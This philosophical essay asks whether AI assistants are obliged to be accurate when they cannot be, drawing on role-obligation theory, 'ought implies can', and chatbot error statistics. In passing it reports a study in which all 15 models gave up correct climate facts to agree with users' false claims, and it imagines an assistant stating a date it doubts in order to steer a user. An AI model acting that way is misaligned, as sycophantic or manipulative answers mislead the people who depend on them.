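# Whether AI assistants are obliged to be accurate when they are not able to be

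## The question and the terms it turns on

An AI assistant is a system, built on a language model, that a company offers to people to answer their questions and carry out tasks for them. Examples include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People who ask an assistant a question expect a correct answer but quite often do not get one, sometimes because the system was unable to give one. The question is whether anyone fails in a duty when that happens. It combines two older philosophical questions: what a role demands of whoever fills it, and whether anyone can have a duty they are unable to carry out.

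Suppose a woman who has moved to a small country asks an assistant when her tax return is due, and she will be fined if she files late. The assistant's best answer is 30 April, which has a 60% chance of being right. This means that if it answered a hundred questions about which it was equally unsure, about sixty of its answers would be correct. It could say the deadline is 30 April without mentioning its doubt, give the date and say that it is unsure, look for the tax authority's page if it has a search tool, or decline to answer and send her to the tax office.

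Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026), which relays reports from the news agency AFP, describes a similar case from before the United States elections of November 2026. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, asked Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash for the last day to request a mail ballot in Pennsylvania. The model gave 3 November, which was election day. The deadline was a week earlier, so a voter who relied on the answer would have requested the ballot too late. It is much less certain how common such errors are. Forum AI found at least one factual error in almost 40% of the answers it examined, but AFP did not report how the company scored them. A non-profit that put voters' real questions to seven chatbots found a clear factual error in only 5.1% of answers, though it judged 13.9% of answers about how to vote outdated or inaccurate.

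### What makes a system an assistant

In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a book-length study written mostly at Google, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) chose to define an assistant by its function rather than its capabilities. A functional definition describes a system that ought to perform administrative tasks for its user, whereas a capability definition describes one that can. Their full definition is an artificial agent with a natural language interface, whose function is to plan and execute sequences of actions on the user's behalf, in one or more domains, in line with the user's expectations. Finding out a tax deadline fits this definition, since they count seeking information among an agent's actions.

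They give two reasons for the choice. First, human assistants hold social roles, and people sort roles by function. A sales assistant who gives poor recommendations is still a sales assistant, because recommending products is the job. Second, if an assistant were by definition a system that performs tasks as its user expects, a system that made a mistake in an email it sent for its user would not be an assistant, which is absurd. Under the functional definition, it is a malfunctioning assistant, as is a system that gives the wrong tax deadline.

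The definition includes the word "ought", but that alone does not establish a duty of accuracy. An obligation, or duty, is something its bearer is required to do, so that failing to do it is a violation and not merely unfortunate. Gabriel and colleagues mean something weaker. They define a system's function as, roughly, what its designers intend it to do, and deliberately leave moral requirements out. In that sense a toaster ought to toast, but nobody thinks a broken toaster has wronged its owner. However, they also draw a comparison with a sales assistant, and they trace what the assistant is supposed to do to contractual duties, which are obligations in the full sense. Much of the dispute is about whether the "ought" that applies to a language model, which has signed no contract, is more like the sales assistant's or the toaster's.

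The clause about the user's expectations is also unstable, because expectations can change. A user who asks for a deadline normally expects the correct date, and accuracy is part of the assistant's function only because users expect it. But someone who has read a warning that the assistant makes mistakes may expect no more than a decent guess, and an answer that is 60% likely to be right, offered as a guess, would then meet her expectations. If the function always follows expectations, a company could lower the standard for its product by printing a disclaimer.

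### Accuracy, truthfulness, honesty and calibration

People use these words almost interchangeably when they complain about an assistant. The differences matter because, on a given question, a system may be able to have one of these properties but not another.

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) defines three of the relevant terms. A system is truthful if everything it states is true, honest if it believes everything it states, and "undeluded" if everything it believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. Honesty alone does not guarantee truthfulness, because an honest system can be mistaken.

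Accuracy requires more than any of these. An answer is accurate when it is true and complete enough for the question. Truthfulness restricts what a system may state, whereas accuracy also requires it to state something. Evans and colleagues note that a system that had no beliefs and made no statements would trivially satisfy all three of their definitions. They compare the gap to the one in logic between soundness (the system derives only truths) and completeness (it derives every truth). A truthful assistant is sound, but an accurate one would also have to be complete, at least for the questions people ask it.

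Evans and colleagues define honesty narrowly, and the deadline case shows why their definition needs a supplement. An adviser who thinks 30 April is somewhat more likely than not, and states it as fact, has perhaps not contradicted her beliefs, but few people would call her straightforward. Honesty in the fuller sense means neither stating what one takes to be false nor hiding one's doubts. They place openness about the limits of one's knowledge under "broad truthfulness", which they would like AI systems to have but consider too vague to turn into a precise standard. They also doubt that present-day systems have beliefs in any clear sense. The deadline case requires only that the system's internal processing favours one date over the others, and only modestly.

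Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. A system is well calibrated if about 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are correct, and likewise for other confidence levels. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so a single reply about a deadline cannot be calibrated or uncalibrated by itself, though it can be part of a calibrated practice.

Now suppose the assistant states without qualification that the deadline is 30 April, and the date is correct. The reply is accurate and truthful, but it is not honest in the fuller sense because it conceals a large doubt. A habit of such replies would also be badly calibrated, since the assistant would sound certain when it had only a 60% chance of being right. Evans and colleagues note that a statement more than 50% likely to be true could still be unacceptable if its wording suggested far more confidence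 than it deserved.

If returns were instead due on 31 March and the assistant stated its doubt, the user would still not have the date she needs. The answer would be inaccurate, though it would be honest and the practice behind it might be perfectly calibrated. Whether it would be truthful depends on the wording. "The deadline is 30 April, but I am not certain" asserts a falsehood despite the caveat, whereas "There is a 60% chance that the deadline is 30 April" asserts no falsehood about the date. Most users would hardly notice the difference, which is a reason not to rely too much on truthfulness alone.

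A reply can also be honest but false if the assistant uses the search tool, finds an official page that is two years out of date, and confidently repeats the filing date it gives. Conversely, an assistant whose internal workings favour 31 May might reply 30 April to make the user file early. If 30 April happened to be right, that reply would be accurate and truthful but dishonest. Declining to answer, which is called abstention in AI testing, is safe on every count except accuracy. An assistant that attached 10% confidence to every date it offered, and was right one time in ten, would be perfectly calibrated but nearly useless to someone filing a tax return.

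### Three claims that cannot all be true

Each of the following is plausible by itself.

1. An AI assistant ought to answer accurately every question within its role.
2. There are questions within its role that it cannot answer accurately.
3. Nobody has an obligation to do what they cannot do.

Three claims appear to conflict: an assistant ought to answer every question in its role accurately, it cannot answer some of those questions accurately, and nobody has an obligation to do what they cannot do. Together they imply that the assistant both has and lacks an obligation to answer those questions accurately. At least one claim must therefore be false, unless a word changes meaning between them. The contradiction holds only if "ought" expresses an obligation, "nobody" includes the assistant, and "cannot" means the same thing in the second and third claims.

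In late 2026 AI models are still unable to answer every factual question accurately, although they have improved quickly. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and business. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on it, at 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and ignores refusals, so the model answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. It answered the rest partially or not at all.

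It could have left more of them unanswered. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the same model on an earlier version of the test in September, the model attempted 93.4% of the questions, including 72.6% of those it did not get right. Google's Gemini 4 Argon is far more cautious, and in the October version it gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it did not get right. But Argon is not in the top three on net score, which implies that it answered at most about half of the questions correctly. The most accurate model therefore still guesses often when it does not know, while Argon, which has the lowest rate of wrong guesses, leaves many questions unanswered.

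Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy for models, so a 22% error rate should not be taken as the rate in everyday use. The test also measures recall, and a model with a search tool might do better. Even so, the figures make it hard to argue that the strongest assistants can now accurately answer whatever people reasonably ask them.

### The ways out

One response is to reject "ought implies can", the long-disputed principle that nobody has an obligation to do what they cannot do. Without the principle, an assistant that gives the wrong deadline has violated its duty even if it had no means of getting the date right. Its inability is at most a reason not to blame it for the violation. This view preserves the idea that the user was owed a correct date, and it fits well with what the philosopher Richard Feldman calls role obligations, the duties that come with a position.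 But if no search tool is available, a duty of accuracy alone favours guessing over declining to answer, because a guess has a 60% chance of fulfilling the duty and declining has none. Mentioning its doubt makes no difference to whether the assistant fulfils that duty, so anyone who rejects the principle will probably want to add a duty of honesty.

Others would replace the duty of accuracy with one that the assistant can always keep. This might be a duty to be honest, to be calibrated, or to avoid what Evans and colleagues call negligent falsehoods, meaning statements unacceptably likely to be false where a system could feasibly have recognised this. They think it unfair to penalise a system for a falsehood when all the information suggested it was true, a view close in spirit to "ought implies can". But their standard almost always permits a system to say nothing, so an assistant that declined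 every question about tax would fully meet it. Evans and colleagues recognise this and say that developers must also aim at usefulness, but a duty to be useful again raises the question of how much the assistant must manage to do. One could also limit the assistant's role to questions it can answer, but then a worse system would have fewer obligations.

The duty might belong to the provider, the company that trains the assistant or offers it to users. A provider has options that the assistant lacks mid-conversation. It can attach a search tool, train the model to express uncertainty, or keep the product away from tax questions. Evans and colleagues would hold the developers responsible if they built a system that does not robustly aim at true statements, or else whoever instructed it badly. They would impose no sanction if an outside source misled the system and the falsehood was not negligent.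 Placing the duty on the provider is attractive because a provider can be sued. The problem remains, though, because no provider can build a system that is always right. A provider can decline to sell a system, but it is unclear whether that option is enough to make perfect accuracy something it "can" deliver.

AI assistants may have no obligation to be accurate. On this view, "an assistant ought to answer accurately" states a functional standard, a measure of how well a thing does what its kind is for. An assistant that gives the wrong deadline is a poor one, or at least performed poorly this time, but it has violated nothing. The contradiction disappears because "ought implies can" applies to obligations, not to functional standards. A toaster that cannot toast is still defective. This view also changes the user's complaint. She can call the product bad, but she can only say that someone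 let her down if she means a person or a company. This answer is therefore often combined with the view that the duty belongs to the provider.

Finally, one can deny that the inability is real. If the deadline is on a government page and the assistant has a search tool, then it is false that the assistant could not have known it. Some errors are plainly avoidable in this way. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* describes a study by University College London for UNESCO in which researchers disputed correct answers that the models had given. All 15 models eventually gave up established facts about the climate and agreed with false claims, although they had evidently been able to answer correctly. But in the same study, the models were right only 33.8% of the time on questions about the combined effect of two climate policies, which the researchers checked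 against a simulation. Searching is unlikely to help much when the answer has to come from a simulator, unless the assistant can run the simulator itself.

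## Duties that come with a role

Richard Feldman developed the idea of a role obligation to solve a puzzle about belief that closely resembles the one about assistants. It seems that people ought to believe what their evidence supports, but nobody can simply choose what to believe. Altschul (2014), in *Epistemic Deontologism and Role-Oughts*, imagines someone asking you to believe, right now, that Oprah is the prime minister of Canada, which you could not do for any amount of money. William Alston argued that obligations require control, and that people therefore have no obligations about what to believe. Feldman agreed that people lack this kind of control, but denied that they need it to have such obligations. Similarly, no reward or instruction will enable an assistant to know a tax deadline it never learned.

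In 1988 Feldman compared a believer's duties to a mortgage. A borrower who has run out of money is still obliged to make this month's payment. Oliveira (2017), in *Deontological Evidentialism, Wide-Scope, and Privileged Values*, notes that Feldman later gave up this comparison because nobody has signed a contract to believe in a particular way. In papers from 2000 and 2001 he turned to roles instead. Teachers ought to explain things clearly, parents ought to take care of their children, and cyclists ought to move in certain ways. On Feldman's view, as Wrenn summarises it in *Why There are no Epistemic Duties*, a teacher who is unable to explain things clearly is a bad teacher but still has an obligation to do so.

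Feldman contrasts role obligations with responsibility obligations, whose violation makes a person blameworthy. He thinks people deserve blame only for what is within their voluntary control, so nobody has a responsibility obligation to do something outside that control. A teacher who baffles her class because she did not bother to prepare has violated both kinds of obligation. If she prepared all weekend and still baffled them, she has violated only the obligation that comes with her role.

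The second teacher has an excuse. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes excuses from justifications. Someone with a justification was not at fault, while someone with an excuse was at fault but it would be inappropriate to blame them. On Feldman's view, an assistant that had no way to find the right deadline would have an excuse for not giving it, but not a justification.

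"Ought" can also describe what usually happens, without reference to roles or blame. *Practical Reasons for Belief* (2011), a Harvard course handout by the philosopher Selim Berker, lists Feldman's example "You ought to be walking by now", which a doctor might say to a patient who is recovering slowly. Similarly, people who say that such an advanced assistant ought to know when tax returns are due may only mean that they are surprised it doesn't.

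Feldman's own claims also became more cautious. Feldman (2008) argues that some sentences about what people ought to believe are true even though people lack control over their beliefs. But Altschul points out that Feldman commits himself only to "ought" and "ought not", not to "duty" or "requirement". Anyone who uses Feldman's idea to argue that assistants have a duty of accuracy is therefore claiming more than he did in 2008.

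### Hardimon's definition

Michael Hardimon's 1994 paper "Role Obligations" makes the stronger claim. It defines a role obligation, in a passage his critic A. John Simmons quotes, as a moral requirement attached to an institutional role. The role's function determines what the requirement is, and the requirement gets its force from the role. Hardimon's institutional roles include political ones such as citizen, family ones such as sister, and occupations such as bus driver.

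Hardimon's definition seems to exclude Feldman's cyclists and believers, who hold no institutional position, but it may fit assistants fairly well. Companies create the position and users recognise it. The definition also requires that a role's function determine what its obligations are, and the function by which Gabriel and colleagues define an assistant could do this. But their notion of function leaves morality out, so a system could have the function of an assistant without having any of the obligations.

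Hardimon argues against what he calls the standard view, that people acquire role obligations by signing on for the role. On that view, obligations from roles people did not sign on for are extremely problematic, if they exist at all. Hardimon thinks this is a distorted picture of morality. Simmons replied in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles* (1996) that a version of the standard view is standard because it is true. If Simmons is right, it is hard to see how an assistant could have role obligations.

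### The argument applied to assistants

Feldman and Hardimon were writing about people. Extended to AI assistants, their ideas give the following argument:

1. Some roles carry obligations, and what counts as performing the role well determines what those obligations are.
2. These obligations do not lapse when the occupant is unable to meet them.
3. "AI assistant" is a role of this kind.
4. Giving accurate answers is part of performing that role well.
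5. Therefore, an AI assistant that cannot answer accurately still has an obligation to do so.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and if they are all true, "ought implies can" is false at least for role obligations.

The argument is stronger than Feldman's original in one respect, because there is much less doubt that "assistant" names a role than that "believer" does. Human assistants have held that role for a long time, whereas philosophers disagree about whether "believer" is a role. *On the Role of Knowers and Corresponding Epistemic Role Oughts* (2021) argues that it is not, and that the relevant duties belong to the role of knower, while *Epistemic citizenship* defends the role-based approach.

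It is less clear that the AI system itself occupies the role. Baum and colleagues apply role obligations to AI, but they assign them to people. In their example, a research-group leader has an AI agent manage her correspondence, and the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. They ask whether her instructions and her checks on the agent's work were adequate to her role, not whether the agent failed in a role of its own. They also recognise separate obligations for the companies that provide and deploy such systems.

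### Roles nobody chose

Altschul objects that people choose the roles in Feldman's examples. A tenant signs a lease, a teacher enters the profession, a couple decides to have a child, and even a cyclist decides to start cycling, so their obligations may be contractual after all. Altschul thinks it is much less obvious that people have such obligations when they are forced into a role. A tenant coerced into signing a lease would have a good argument that he owes no rent. Altschul also doubts that a woman who became a mother through rape, and does not want to be a parent, has a parent's obligations.

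An AI assistant did not choose its role either. Altschul notes that nobody could have offered believers a contract before they had beliefs, because agreeing to a contract requires them. Similarly, before a company trained the model to be an assistant, there was nothing that could meaningfully have accepted or refused the job. If role obligations require consent, an AI assistant has none, however accurate it is able to be.

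Duties that come with a role may not require consent. Most people never chose to be a sister or a citizen, yet many would say that sisters and citizens have duties. Courts summon jurors without asking whether they want to serve, and a juror still ought to listen to the evidence. A defender of the standard view could reply that the juror's duty comes from what she might do to the defendant, who could go to prison because she wasn't paying attention. The role itself would only put her in a position to harm him. This reply saves the standard view, but it also implies that an assistant could have duties because of how its answers affect users, if it can have duties at all.

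Choice may also explain why inability does not cancel an obligation. *How We Choose our Beliefs* argues that people blame teachers who are incapable of teaching well because they did not have to become teachers. If they had no choice, they would still be bad teachers, but they would deserve pity. Feldman could accept most of this, since on Wrenn's account he reserves blame for responsibility obligations. But the example still weakens his case. The tenant who cannot pay this month could have rented a cheaper flat, and the incompetent teacher could have found another job, so it is easy to say that they still ought to do what they now cannot. An assistant had no such choice but its provider did, which is one reason to think that the obligation belongs to the provider.

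Feldman answered the objection about choice in 2008, before Altschul's paper. He saw no reason to limit role oughts to voluntary roles. For example, people ought to chew before they swallow, although nobody chose to be an eater, and there are also ways they ought to breathe.

These examples show that "ought" can apply to someone who never accepted a role, but they also suggest that this kind of "ought" may be weak. A man who bolts his dinner eats badly without wronging anyone or violating a duty. If assistants ought to be accurate only in the sense that eaters ought to chew, the "ought" applies even though they never chose their role, but it is not an obligation in the ordinary sense.

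### Toothless Mortimer

Altschul objects to the eating and breathing examples for a different reason. People don't choose to be eaters, but they normally control how they eat. For example, you could accept or refuse a friend's offer of $10 to swallow a piece of steak whole. The eating example therefore doesn't show that people can be obligated to do what they cannot do. To show that, Feldman would need an eater who is unable to chew.

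Altschul describes Toothless Mortimer, who never developed any teeth and is at a wedding reception with a plate of filet mignon in front of him. If eaters ought to chew even when they can't, then Mortimer ought to chew his steak. Altschul finds this absurd, and thinks it would be insulting for another guest to tell Mortimer that he ought to chew. Feldman could reply that the rule has exceptions, but Mortimer would be an exception only because he cannot chew, and accepting that reason means accepting "ought implies can".

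The example makes it hard to maintain that role obligations never lapse when people can't meet them, though it is less clear that they always do. Defenders of Feldman might say that the guest's remark is rude and pointless but still true, a common reply in the debate about "ought implies can". Few people would say that the incompetent teacher has no obligation to explain things clearly because she is bad at it, probably because her pupils depend on her, whereas nobody depends on Mortimer's chewing. An assistant is like the teacher in this respect, because the woman who asks about her tax return is relying on the answer.

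Altschul himself thinks that "ought" implies "can", and he proposes a different account of what people ought to do when they lack direct control. In his example, a mother tells her son Timmy to go to sleep. Timmy cannot fall asleep at will, but he can get into bed, turn out the light and close his eyes. Altschul thinks this is all his mother can require of him, so Timmy has not disobeyed her if he then lies awake all night.

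Another of Altschul's examples is even closer to the problem with assistants. Ellie's parents let her see a horror film on condition that she does not watch the violent parts. When a murder is about to happen, she leaves for the lobby. But the cinema has just installed screens there showing the same film, and she sees the murder anyway. Altschul says she has met her obligation, because she did what she could reasonably expect to work.

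On this account, an assistant's obligation is to do what tends to produce accurate answers, such as searching, checking one source against another and reconsidering a doubtful answer. Suppose it searches for the filing deadline and finds an official page that is out of date but appears current. If it then gives the wrong date, it has, like Ellie, violated no obligation. If it has a search tool but answers from memory although it is unsure, it has failed to meet its obligation, even if the date happens to be right.

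An advantage of this account is that the assistant can usually meet its obligation. A disadvantage is that if the assistant searches carefully but gives the wrong date, the user has no complaint against it, although she still pays the fine. Altschul accepts a similar result for beliefs, separating whether a belief is good from whether the believer did everything one could expect of her. Likewise, one could criticise the assistant's answer without claiming that the assistant neglected a duty.

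### Assassins and tyrants

The objections so far allow that a role can create obligations for someone who accepts it and can perform it. Berker's Harvard handout mentions a challenge to that assumption: "Assassins ought to kill their victims without getting blood everywhere." An assassin who makes a mess has done his job badly, but it hardly follows that he had a real obligation to kill neatly, since he should not have been killing anyone. Berker says it is controversial whether a role can create a requirement on its own, regardless of the reasons for and against being in it.

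The philosopher Hilary Kornblith made a similar criticism of Feldman in 2001, which Oliveira quotes. Even if a good tyrant ought to be particularly brutal, nobody would say that a man who wants to be a good tyrant simply ought to be brutal, and the same goes for con artists and thieves. Kornblith asks why, then, people ought without qualification to do whatever makes someone a good believer. Feldman had written that it is "our plight to be believers", but Kornblith does not think being stuck in a role makes it binding. People have forced others into slavery and prostitution, and nobody concludes that the victims ought to perform those roles well.

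Kornblith's examples show that even if an AI assistant's only purpose is to answer questions, it does not follow that the assistant is obliged to answer them well.

Oliveira uses some simple logic to clarify the criticism. Let R mean that someone occupies a role, P that they perform it well, and O( ) that something is obligatory. There are two ways to understand a role obligation:

- Narrow scope: R → O(P). If you occupy the role, you are obliged to perform it well.
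- Wide scope: O(R → P). You are obliged to make it the case that, if you occupy the role, you perform it well.

If you occupy the role, the narrow version implies that you have an obligation to perform it well. The wide version implies only an obligation not to occupy the role while performing it badly, or O(not both R and not-P), so you can comply by performing well or by leaving the role. Oliveira reads Kornblith as saying that role oughts have wide scope and therefore lack real force. Oliveira thinks this is a mistake, because a requirement that people can meet in two ways is still a requirement.

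A wide-scope duty would be easier for assistants to keep. Oliveira defends one for people who inform others. He thinks it would be an intolerable burden if everyone had to be a good source on any subject somebody might ask about. In his view, people owe it to each other that if they inform someone about something, they are a good source on it, so they can also comply by not informing anyone.

If assistants have only this duty, an assistant that does not know when tax returns are due can avoid being a bad source by declining to answer. It can do the same with any other question it cannot answer, as long as it recognizes that it cannot. But the duty also permits it to decline every question, which was the difficulty with the standard that Evans and colleagues proposed. The narrow version gives the user more, because it requires the assistant to answer and to be right, but it brings back the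 conflict with "ought implies can".

Oliveira's own objection to Feldman is that what counts as good in a role has no authority merely because it counts as good in that role, though it could have authority for some other reason. This objection does not depend on scope. Oliveira imagines a father who tells his son that he ought to be a Patriots fan because he was born in Boston and a good New Englander supports the Patriots. The father may be right about what makes a good New Englander, but his son has no obligation to care about football. In another example, the two are robbing a bank, and the father says that the son ought to threaten the guard because that is what good bank robbers do. Oliveira suggests that the values with authority over people are those they would endorse under ideal reflection, because these reflect what they care about most deeply.

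The objection still applies to the reasoning, even though an assistant that answers tax questions is not an assassin or a bank robber. Suppose criminals set up an AI assistant to send fraudulent messages to bank customers. It does this job better if it gets each customer's name and branch right, but nobody would say it is obliged to get them right. In the tax case, accuracy matters because a woman will otherwise pay a fine, and that would be a reason to care about accuracy whether or not anyone called the system an assistant.

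One could limit the argument to roles that there is good reason to have. That would exclude the assassin and the fraudulent assistant, but those reasons would then explain much of what the argument attributed to the role. It is also unclear how the values in Oliveira's own proposal, which depend on what someone most deeply cares about, could bind a language model that may not care about anything. They could more easily bind the people who build it and offer it to the public.

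### Moral duties under another name

Wrenn thinks Feldman's account may be circular. Feldman explains a believer's duties in terms of good performance, so he needs to say what good performance is without mentioning those duties. Saying that good believers follow their evidence does not help much, because the most obvious way to distinguish evidence from other information is that evidence creates duties about what to believe. Wrenn acknowledges that there are other accounts of evidence. Timothy Williamson, for example, holds that a person's evidence is whatever that person knows.

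Assistants are easier to deal with, because people design them for a purpose. We can say that giving correct filing dates is part of being a good assistant without appealing to any duty. But this raises another problem, which Wrenn illustrates with a thermostat. A thermostat set to 75 degrees in a 70-degree room ought to turn on the heater, but like the toaster, it has no duty to do so. A defender of the argument about assistants has to explain why an assistant is obliged to perform well when a thermostat is not, and cannot point to a contract, as one could for a human sales assistant.

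Wrenn mainly argues that supposed role duties are moral duties under another name. He asks the reader to imagine "parental duties", which parents have purely as parents, independently of morality and the law. A parent whose child needs medical care would have a parental duty to get it. But she already has a moral duty to get it, and if she does nothing, she fails morally. The separate parental duty adds nothing, so Wrenn sees no reason to believe in it. He compares it to the vital forces people once thought living things contained, which biochemistry made unnecessary.

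Wrenn treats the duties of believers in the same way. People need accurate beliefs to get what they want, and they often depend on other people's, as when someone asks for directions to a restaurant. He argues that everyone therefore has a moral duty to believe what their evidence favours, although other considerations can outweigh this duty. On his account, there is no need for an additional duty that comes from being a believer.

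A user who asks an assistant about a deadline depends on the answer just as a stranger who asks for directions does. If Wrenn is right, that reliance, rather than the assistant's role, could explain the assistant's duty. But it would no longer be a duty to be accurate, since Wrenn says his argument does not imply a moral requirement to have true beliefs.

Wrenn explains why with a case of Russian roulette. Kidnappers force Jack to choose between two six-chamber revolvers and will fire the one he picks at him once. Revolver A has bullets in every chamber except the fifth, and revolver B has a bullet only in the fifth. Jack knows this, but not that the kidnappers have arranged to fire the fifth chamber whichever gun he picks. Revolver A would save his life, but Wrenn thinks Jack ought to choose B because it is the better choice given the information he has.

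By the same reasoning, an assistant that thinks 30 April is 60% likely to be the deadline should do whatever is most likely to help the user, given the information it has. If it has no search tool, that probably means giving her the date, saying that it is unsure, and suggesting that she check with the tax office. It can do this without knowing the deadline.

Wrenn bases these duties on the fact that believers are moral agents who depend on other moral agents. If an assistant is not a moral agent, it has no such duties, however much people rely on it, and any duty must fall on the people responsible for it. Wrenn's argument also does not show that duties lapse when someone is unable to fulfil them. He discusses Sue, who is completely paralysed and cut off from the outside world, and says that she still has moral obligations to other people but has a perfect excuse for not fulfilling them.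 He has no settled view on what sort of control a duty requires. Someone could therefore agree with Wrenn that role duties are moral duties and still think that they apply to those who cannot fulfil them.

### Whether accuracy is part of the role

Feldman's own account of the believer does not support a duty of accuracy, even if accuracy may seem an obvious part of performing well as an assistant. *Feldman on the Epistemic Value of Truth* reports his view that a person who follows the evidence to a false belief has succeeded as a believer, while someone who reasons badly and happens to arrive at the truth has not. If assistants are like believers, an assistant that carefully follows misleading evidence to the wrong deadline has done what it ought to do, and one that guesses the right deadline by luck has not.

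An assistant's role might be more like a tenant's than a believer's. A tenant who tried hard to earn the rent still owes it, because the landlord wants the money. Likewise, the woman asked her question because she needed the date, and careful reasoning is valuable to her mainly because it tends to produce the right one. If the roles are alike in this way, the assistant's duty is to give the correct date, and careful work at most excuses it for failing.

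Feldman's teacher is somewhere in between. She ought to explain things clearly, which is more than making an effort, but Feldman does not say that she must get every pupil to understand. An assistant might have a similar duty to make good use of the information it can reach and to show how reliable its answers are. It could meet this duty by telling the woman that the deadline is probably 30 April and that she should check, even if returns are due on 31 March. An assistant that did this well but had only outdated information would still give many wrong dates. Its users would have good reason to switch to a better one, but it would not have failed in its duty to them.

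## Whether an obligation requires the ability to meet it

According to the principle that "ought implies can", nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. Toothless Mortimer therefore has no duty to chew, but neither does Feldman's incompetent teacher have a duty to explain things clearly. Philosophers usually associate the principle with Immanuel Kant, although some trace it back to Augustine and Pelagius, and a Roman legal maxim says that nobody is obliged to do the impossible. People who argue about the principle often have different versions in mind, and some versions allow an assistant to have a duty to be accurate even when it cannot be.

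### What the principle says

In *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, Vranas (2007) defends a precise version of the principle that an obligation requires the ability to meet it. On this version, it is conceptually necessary that anyone who has an objective, pro tanto obligation at a certain time to do something also has, at that time, both the ability and the opportunity to do it. Each of these qualifications excludes some other version of the principle.

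An objective obligation depends on the facts, whereas a subjective one depends on what a person has good reason to believe. Suppose tax returns are due on 31 March, but everything an AI assistant has seen points to 30 April. An objective obligation to give the correct date would require it to say 31 March, and a subjective one, 30 April. A pro tanto obligation is one that some reason supports, though other reasons may outweigh it.

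"Implies" could mean several things. Vranas means that "ought" entails "can" by virtue of the concepts involved, as "Smith is my uncle" entails "Smith is male". Some philosophers think that "ought" only presupposes "can". Others think that a speaker who says "ought" merely suggests "can" in conversation, without being committed to it. On this reading, it could be misleading but true to say that an assistant ought to give a date it has no way of knowing.

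"Can" is the hardest of the three words to apply to an assistant. Vranas defines ability as having the necessary skills, physical capacities and knowledge, and opportunity as being in a situation where one can use them. Someone can have an ability without being likely to succeed, as when a chess player is able to beat an opponent who usually beats her. But she must know how to play, and someone who moves the pieces at random cannot play chess, even if every move happens to be legal.

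Vranas (2018), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can Obey*, adds the case of a person who has forgotten the ten-digit combination to a safe and cannot find it out. She can dial any ten digits, including the right ones. But because she does not know how to open the safe without forcing it, she is unable to do so, even if she then dials the combination by luck. She therefore has no obligation to open it, even if she promised to.

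An assistant can likewise produce any date, including the correct one. If the deadline is 31 March and nothing in the system favours that date, the assistant is like the person at the safe. If the deadline is 30 April, the assistant is more like the weaker chess player, because its training modestly favours the right date. Whether it can answer correctly, and so whether it could have an objective duty to, may then depend on what the deadline is, which it does not know.

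### Why obligations might require ability

Several arguments for the principle are older than Vranas's. It seems pointless to advise people to do what they cannot do, and unfair to blame them for not doing it. People also tend to stop saying that someone ought to do something when they learn that she can't. Vranas thinks that none of these arguments establishes his version of the principle. For example, the argument from blame has little force against Feldman, because he already separates blame from violating a role obligation.

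Vranas offers an argument with three premises instead:

1. If an agent has an obligation to do something, the agent has a reason to do it.
2. If an agent has a reason to do something, doing it is one of the agent's potential actions.
3. If something is one of an agent's potential actions, the agent can do it.

It follows that an agent can do whatever it has an obligation to do. Vranas supports the first premise by noting that obligations of each kind come with reasons of the same kind, so moral obligations come with moral reasons and prudential obligations with prudential ones. The third premise is true by definition, because he uses "potential action" to mean something an agent can actually do. Lifting a truck with his bare hands is conceivable, but it is not a potential action of his.

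The argument therefore depends almost entirely on its second premise. Vranas says that reasons for action correspond to potential actions just as reasons for belief correspond to potential beliefs, but he admits that this premise may be more controversial than the principle itself. An opponent could hold that people have a reason to do whatever it would be good for them to do, even if they cannot do it. Vranas replies that somebody whose baby is in the path of a train would then have a reason to run faster than light. He replies similarly to the theory that people must do whatever a deity commands, which would oblige someone to drink the Pacific Ocean within a minute if the deity ordered it. He considers both implications clearly false.

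These replies work well against a theory that ignores ability altogether, but a more moderate opponent could avoid them by saying that reasons depend on what a competent occupant of the role could do, rather than on what this particular one can do. Competent teachers can explain fractions and a competent assistant could give the filing date, but no parent can outrun light. The incompetent teacher would therefore still have her duty, and nobody would have a duty to drink an ocean. Vranas would reject this proposal because it still gives the teacher a reason to do something she can't do, but he would need a different answer from the one he gives about the train.

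### Duties that seem to outlast the ability

Vranas opens his paper with a student who went to the cinema instead of writing an essay. At 8:57 she tells her professor that she cannot hand it in by 9, and so has no obligation to. The professor answers that this would let people escape their obligations by making themselves unable to fulfil them. Vranas also describes a man who boards a plane to Seattle half an hour before his wedding in Boston, and a debtor who is robbed ten minutes before a repayment is due. In all three cases, the obligation seems to last until the deadline.

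Vranas thinks that an obligation ends as soon as the person becomes unable to fulfil it, and that new obligations usually replace it. The debtor must repay as soon as she can, perhaps with interest, and the bridegroom must at least apologise. Everyone agrees that these obligations end eventually, since nobody at 9:01 has an obligation to hand in an essay by 9, but they disagree about when. An opponent who says that the student's obligation lasts until 9 would apparently have to point out that, until then, typing an essay at superhuman speed is still logically possible. Vranas doubts that such exotic possibilities could affect her obligations.

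Vranas also describes someone who promised to return a friend's rare book by 9 but lost it abroad. At 8:30 she gets the chance to buy the only other copy, which would satisfy the friend just as well. She is now obligated to buy it and hand it over. She clearly isn't obligated to deliver both copies, so he concludes that the original obligation has already ended.

Someone whose obligation ends early can still deserve blame. The bridegroom deserves blame for boarding the plane, because at that moment he still had an obligation to be in Boston. Vranas thinks people also blame the bridegroom for missing the wedding because it is a bad consequence of something blameworthy. Vranas also points out that his opponents must accept that people can sometimes get rid of their obligations, since a student who kills her professor no longer has to hand in an essay to him.

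An assistant that never learned the filing date differs from the student and the bridegroom, because it could not have given the right answer at any earlier time. But an assistant allowed twenty searches per session might waste them all before the woman asks about her tax return. On Vranas's view, it would then no longer be obliged to give the correct date, and any fault would lie in having wasted the searches. If the provider had removed the search tool to save money, the provider would have made the choice that left the assistant unable to answer correctly.

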